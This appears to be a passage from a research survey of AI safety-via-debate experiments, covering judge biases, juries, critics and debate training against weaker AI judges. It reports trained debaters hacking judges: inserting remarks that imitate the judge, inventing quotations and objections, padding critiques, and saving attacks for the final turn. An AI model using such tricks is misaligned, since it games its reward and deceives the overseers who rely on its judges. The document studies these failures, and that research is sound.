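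*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) is devoted to human error. *Judge hacking* means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper as showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and as calling urgently for solutions. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that good average accuracy is not enough, because a protocol has to withstand the worst claims an adversary can reach. They propose juries with diverse members as one possible defence, but warn that a larger jury will not help if its members share the same biases.

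### How far rhetoric moves a verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and three co-authors at Brown University tested whether debaters can sway human judges by how they present an argument. The debates were about detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches, without inventing facts, and a participant who had not read the story decided who was guilty.

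The researchers used four stories to produce four plain debates and 64 in which one side used a rhetorical technique aimed at a known bias in human judgement. They applied each of four techniques equally often to the honest and dishonest sides, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. This design separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right, though one technique also added a supporting reason and so changed more than style.

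After exclusions, 369 people judged one debate each and received a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The full difference between using a technique and facing an opponent who uses it is twice that, or about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone because relatively few people saw each one.

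A shift of this size can reduce a jury's accuracy more than a single judge's. Suppose 55% of people would side with the truth in a plain debate, but only 46.4% would when the other side uses rhetoric. A single judge's chance of being right falls by 8.6 percentage points. If 101 people vote independently, the majority's chance of being right falls from about 84% to 23%.

The estimate probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues tested every altered debate on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model towards the side using the technique and moved none away. But the debaters did not adapt to individual judges or learn from their verdicts, as a debater in training would. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model did learn to manipulate an AI judge during training.

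Spotting the technique seemed to help. The 88 people (30%) who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would improve verdicts, since the people who noticed these things may have been better judges to begin with.

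Participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two, so the gap could also be due to differences in difficulty between the two pairs. The two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 52%, little better than guessing. Participants gave no verdict before the debate, so the experiment cannot show whether debate helped them.

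### Judges before and after a debate

People also judge arguments by what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat this in *Confirmation Bias* as a source of systematic error in supervising AI models. Carro and colleagues measured it by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate. They asked about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror molecules. About half the judges began with the right general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one.

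Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. They wrote simultaneously, so neither had the advantage of speaking last. In a comparison condition called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which might be false, and the judge could question the model.

The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. Among those who judged alone after a debate on the question itself, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused, but the judges started below chance, and their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance. They were still wrong 42% of the time, which is far from the reliability that a deep argument tree requires.

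Judges who felt more confident after the debate were right more often. In a combined sample from two of the conditions, accuracy was about 61% overall and 75% among judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Keeping only these verdicts would discard 72% of the sample.

Results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows four of them without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
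|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so a debate could add little.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a fixed bias by instructing them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate did not reliably overcome this bias. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. Some of the judges' resistance to changing their minds may therefore have come from following the first instruction.

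### Juries

Adding judges reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Let e be each judge's error rate, K the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of the jury's error as

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r].

When the correlation between judges' errors, r, is 0, going from three judges to seven reduces the variance of their average error by 57%. When r = 0.5, the reduction is only 14%, and even an unlimited number of judges would have no lower variance than two independent ones. When r = 1, adding judges does not reduce the variance.

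The small models shared most of their mistakes. The researchers formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. These judges decided whether an answer was correct without hearing opposing debaters, but shared mistakes also limit how much voting can help any panel that judges a leaf.

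Carro and colleagues found that human judges were most accurate as a group when their votes were weighted by confidence. The share of correct group verdicts under this method rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, barely above the 61% for individual judges in the combined sample. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards. The voting figures come from recombining the answers of people in other conditions, not from a separate experiment.

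The researchers instructed some members of each AI jury to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. The true belief had a one-judge majority in half the juries, and the false belief had one in the rest. A jury that followed its majority would therefore be right about 50% of the time.

| Jury | Final accuracy with 3 judges | Final accuracy with 7 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, after discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
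| Different models, after discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Copies of one model, simple vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies of one model, vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. Diversity among the models had a clearer effect than the number of judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

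The way judges changed their answers during discussion may explain this. In three-member panels of copies, a judge who was right but outvoted gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was wrong and outvoted adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so outvoted judges were more likely to adopt the correct answer than to abandon it. Among panels of copies where most members started with the right belief, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

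The members of the diverse panels also had different personas, such as age and occupation, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models alone. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for a question that every juror would get wrong. Voudouris and his co-authors worry most about that kind of search.

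## Experiments on debate rounds and weak judges, 2022–2026

An extra turn lets one debater answer the other's false claims, but it also gives the judge more to misread. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger, but few experiments have varied the number of turns, and even fewer have also varied the quality of the judge.

### Stories the judge has not read

Early experiments with people used QuALITY, a collection of hard comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran one experiment with a single turn of argument and another with two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither format made the judges significantly more accurate.

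A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using debates that the judge could end at any point. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, had read a science fiction story. The judge, who had not read it, saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time.

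Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for, so another round was worth having if the judge expected to gain more than 0.05 bits from it. Rounds of human debate provided 0.09 bits on average. Judges stopped after an average of 2.7 rounds, having seen 3.5% of the story.

Some judges ended the debate too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. But the experiment can't show how much a longer debate helps, because judges chose the length themselves and may have let debates on harder questions run longer.

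When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, each round added almost no information, and debate (78%) did no better than consultancy (80%). About a third of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that AI debaters improved judges' accuracy on the same kind of question. For every argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. After three rounds, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw no arguments. In tests of up to six rounds with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second. However, 7 of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire said that more than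 three rounds would be useful.

### When the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, the debaters knew facts that the judge lacked, so a debate could help just by passing some of them on. That benefit disappears when the judge has the same information. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in front of another copy of GPT-4 on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them the judge did worse than a model answering alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debate.

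Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this more widely, with nine tasks and judges of several strengths. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but they point out that consultancy is easy to beat because half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. Compared with a judge who answered the question alone, debate helped when a text was hidden from the judge and made little or no difference otherwise. Changing the number of turns had little effect. They suspected that the usual training of language models prepares them to answer questions but not to judge debates, so the judges may have done worse than they could.

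### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for these mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The same model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution, and the two sides argue. A weaker judge sees the problem, solution and arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. Unlike most earlier debaters, the critic can agree, so neither side has to defend a position it considers false.

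The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which averages a score for "correct" verdicts and a score for "incorrect" verdicts. The first score is the harmonic mean of the share of "correct" verdicts that were right and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. The second is calculated the same way for "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

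The table shows how much adding a critic improved this score compared with a solver arguing alone. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
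| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, which is still significant. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three successful pairs, but not in the other two. The judges in those two pairs also checked less often once a critic appeared, and tended to treat its opinion as testimony to summarise.

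Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. The judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect checking and then adopting a better evaluator's opinion. In terms of game search, this improved the scoring of the leaf, while greater depth contributed very little. When the researchers removed every speech after the critic's opening statement, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

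Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable overall. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the weak judge. On this account, a judge below that level can't use what the critic tells it, so making the judge weaker doesn't steadily increase the value of debate.

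### A debate tree searched in full

Most debate experiments produce one transcript per question. For *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, built and searched a small game tree for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of 50,000 leaves. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each leaf by the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

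The group then carried the scores back up by a softened form of minimax. Strict minimax would always take the critique with the lowest score. *Best-of-n* selection instead imagines a critic who draws n critiques from the pool at random and keeps the best of them. If a pool has N members ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that this procedure selects the one ranked r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

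With ten draws from a pool of 50 arguments, the best argument has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random pick. Increasing n, the number of draws, brings the procedure closer to true minimax. By changing n, the group could vary how strongly the solver's and critic's arguments were selected for winning, without writing any new ones.

The experiments used 28 questions on competitive programming, an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, and formal proofs in the language Lean. With no critic, choosing the programs that the judge preferred made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal, the third ply, raised accuracy further. With the same debaters and judge, a rebuttal also helped on the puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Letting the solver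 think longer instead, to match the length of a full debate, worked less well than debate on programs and puzzles but better on proofs.

A follow-up analysis separated two uses of the extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solution. Selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except for programs when the debate also had a rebuttal. The small benefit from selection is surprising because the method was designed around an opponent who attacks as hard as possible.

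Leaf error is a plausible reason. Suppose ten critiques are equally good and the judge's scores for them differ only by independent normal errors. The average of the ten scores has a standard deviation about a third that of a single score. The lowest score has a standard deviation about three fifths that of a single score, and it is also too low by an average of 1.5 single-score standard deviations. Taking the minimum helps only if some critiques contain something the rest lack, such as an input on which the program fails.

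In one of the group's examples, a critique led the judge to the right verdict despite an arithmetic error. The problem asks for the expected number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. The program returned N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. A weak critique tested several small cases and concluded that the formula fit them all, so the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique said that for two arms of length 1 the formula gives 6 when the answer is 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other, but the judge didn't notice the mistake.

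### Training against a frozen judge

All these tests used models that hadn't been trained to debate, whereas training gives a model thousands of chances to discover what the judge will accept. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. The debaters were again assigned their answers and argued about a story that the judge couldn't read.

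*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, is the closest test so far of depth against evaluator quality. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. *Reward hacking* means that the model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task better.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems and used the known answers only to measure the results. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and could solve about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared three formats.

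1. Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
2. Bob, played by the same model, sees the solution and criticises it before the judge decides.
3. Alice also writes a rebuttal to Bob's critique.

The judge voted eight times on each transcript. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. After training, only Alice's first answer matters, because that is what a user would receive.

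Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because on a task with no known answers a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked.

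The researchers measured the judge's quality by the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice learns to fool it, so that it accepts 74 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.24. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, because most of the answers it accepts are still right.

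In the runs with no critic, this coefficient fell steadily. Alice learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer and these tricks did not appear, although Alice still took mathematical shortcuts.

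#### The rebuttal and the weakened judge

In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding Alice's rebuttal showed no benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a critique improved both the judge's coefficient and Alice's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved them further. Alice's accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost the same as with the normal judge and a critique alone.

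Quiescence search in chess suggests a way to understand this. An evaluator that could recognise an imminent recapture on its own would gain less from the extra plies. Similarly, a judge needs Alice to answer Bob's objection only if it can't check the objection itself, since it may then believe one he has invented. Against the weakened judge, Bob did invent objections, making up quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. After her rebuttals, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

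This result seems to conflict with the threshold Elasky and colleagues describe, below which a weak judge gains nothing, but both may be true. The rebuttals in the Elasky study came from models that had never trained against the judge, so there was less manipulation to undo. The DeepMind team also weakened a fairly capable judge by limiting how much it could reason, but left its knowledge of mathematics intact. A smaller model might have responded differently.

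The two groups that tested trained or selected critics disagree more directly about whether the critic has to improve. In Arcadia Alignment's trees, an ordinary critic did about as well as an optimised one. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that Alice and Bob have to train together. The results may differ partly because a solver in training can learn a trick that gets past a fixed critic every time, whereas best-of-n selection starts afresh on every question. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method.

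Such tricks carried over well in the DeepMind data. Under an AI judge, the reward was nearly as high on new problems as on the training problems. The gap was much larger when models were trained on true answers. The researchers think this is because the judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a liar who finds a systematic error can reuse it on new questions with little further learning.

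### A critic who can also cheat

The debate runs succeeded only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In a post about the same experiments, they report that without a limit, Bob hacked the judge by writing longer critiques, which the judge favoured. He won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the debaters.

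The limit's drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. It restricts how much a debater can say in one turn, not the number of turns, but its purpose is similar to that of a depth limit. A longer critique gives Bob more ways to steer the debate to a state that the judge misjudges, just as a deeper search gives a chess program more leaves at which its evaluator may be wrong.

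Bob also has the advantage of replying to a finished solution, while Alice has to write one that will survive any objection he might raise. The DeepMind team partly welcomes this, because it wants Alice's solution to face the strongest possible attack. Bob can therefore lie without defeating the purpose of the debate, as long as Alice still earns more by being right.

To find out how good Bob could become, the researchers also trained him on the true answers while keeping Alice fixed. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Even a critic trained on the true answers did not remove the judge's errors. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict.

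### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment with a different outcome. The solver in that experiment also became more accurate during training, but the critic fooled the judge more and more. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion, and the questions came from MATH, an older set of competition problems. The critic spoke once in one format, while a longer format let the solver reply and the critic speak again.

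In the longer format, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution harshly. Often it agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the turn limit, like the depth limit in a minimax search, left no room for a reply.

The solver could improve under such a judge as long as right solutions still earned more reward than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones rejects nearly everything, yet a right solution still earns five times as much on average. The collapse in the DeepMind runs without a word limit shows that this incentive can fail, presumably once the critic wins so consistently that right and wrong solutions earn almost the same.

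Several differences in set-up could explain why judge hacking got worse in one experiment and not in the other.

- The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the judge's task was largely solved as well. The DeepMind team thinks this is why the other researchers restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have been the model learning to work within that limit.
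- Each turn could also run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. DeepMind's critics had at most 150.
- The critic had the last word in both formats of the Qwen experiment. In DeepMind's three-turn format, the solver did.
- DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, and it updated all of the model's parameters.

Nobody has varied these one at a time. The main Qwen results also come from a single training run for each format, so chance may account for part of the difference.

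### How training changes the judge's error rate

DeepMind's abstract states that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether this gap in ability or the quality of the judge itself matters more. Without using debate, Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems against various frozen judges, in 12 combinations.

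The table covers the smaller model. At the start, Wang fixed each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers, and then measured how many wrong answers passed it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
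| OLMo-2, 1B | 43% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |

Judges that started out better at ranking right answers above wrong ones generally ended up less badly fooled (rank correlation −0.69). The link with the gap in ability between judge and model was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance. In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters was fooled about 3.5 times sooner than one with 7 billion, even though the smaller judge had the larger lead over its model. The larger judge also supervised the larger model. However, 12 combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations with confidence. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they supervised, so the experiment barely tests the case DeepMind had in mind.

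For a model of debate, the change between the two columns matters as much as the ranking of the judges. Calculations about argument trees usually treat the judge's error rate at the leaves as fixed. Here, the best judge's rate of accepting wrong answers roughly tripled within 150 training steps, so a liar who has to defend a single false leaf before that judge would win 16% of the time at the start and 47% later. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary answers, before training begins, would greatly underestimate its leaf error.

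### From three turns to a deep tree

None of these experiments has a deep tree in the sense of debate theory. The debates last two or three turns, or a few rounds, with no levels of decomposition. The judge reads the original question and the whole exchange, so another turn changes what the judge sees and therefore the chance of a leaf error. In Beal's model and the 243-leaf calculation, by contrast, errors accumulate because more leaves can affect the result.

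That kind of accumulation would be hard to detect in so few turns. In Beal's model with two moves per position, a 5% error at the leaves becomes 7.3% after two plies. A researcher would need about 1,700 independent debates at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates in total, and Arcadia Alignment's main results are based on 28 questions. The finding that rebuttals make little difference is therefore compatible with error growth that would be serious after ten plies.

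The mathematics debates also can't be decided by checking one leaf, which is what would make a deep debate easy to judge. In the debate about counting primes, one false leaf decides the outcome, so the judge only has to check a single number. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. That answer might be right by luck even if Bob finds a false step, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The solutions are also short enough for Bob to read every step, which gives Alice little opportunity to make an obfuscated argument.

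The short debates provide evidence about the bottom of a larger tree, where a judge has to settle one last disagreement between two trained opponents. There, a critique can protect the judge from a dishonest solver, a rebuttal can protect a weak judge from a dishonest critic, and either debater may learn to manipulate the judge if the rules allow it. How often the judge's mistakes would decide a long argument depends on how many such disagreements the debaters can choose from, and the experiments give them very few.

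Searching a deeper tree in full would quickly get too expensive. Arcadia Alignment's trees cost about $500 per question for the debaters alone, and a fourth turn with 20 replies to every rebuttal would add a million model calls and bring the cost to roughly $10,000 per question. The group mentions Monte Carlo tree search as a cheaper substitute, but the part of the tree it explores would depend on how hard each debater was trying to win, so the researchers could no longer vary that effort afterwards. Training avoids the cost of search, but it did not produce truthful arguments in Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate.
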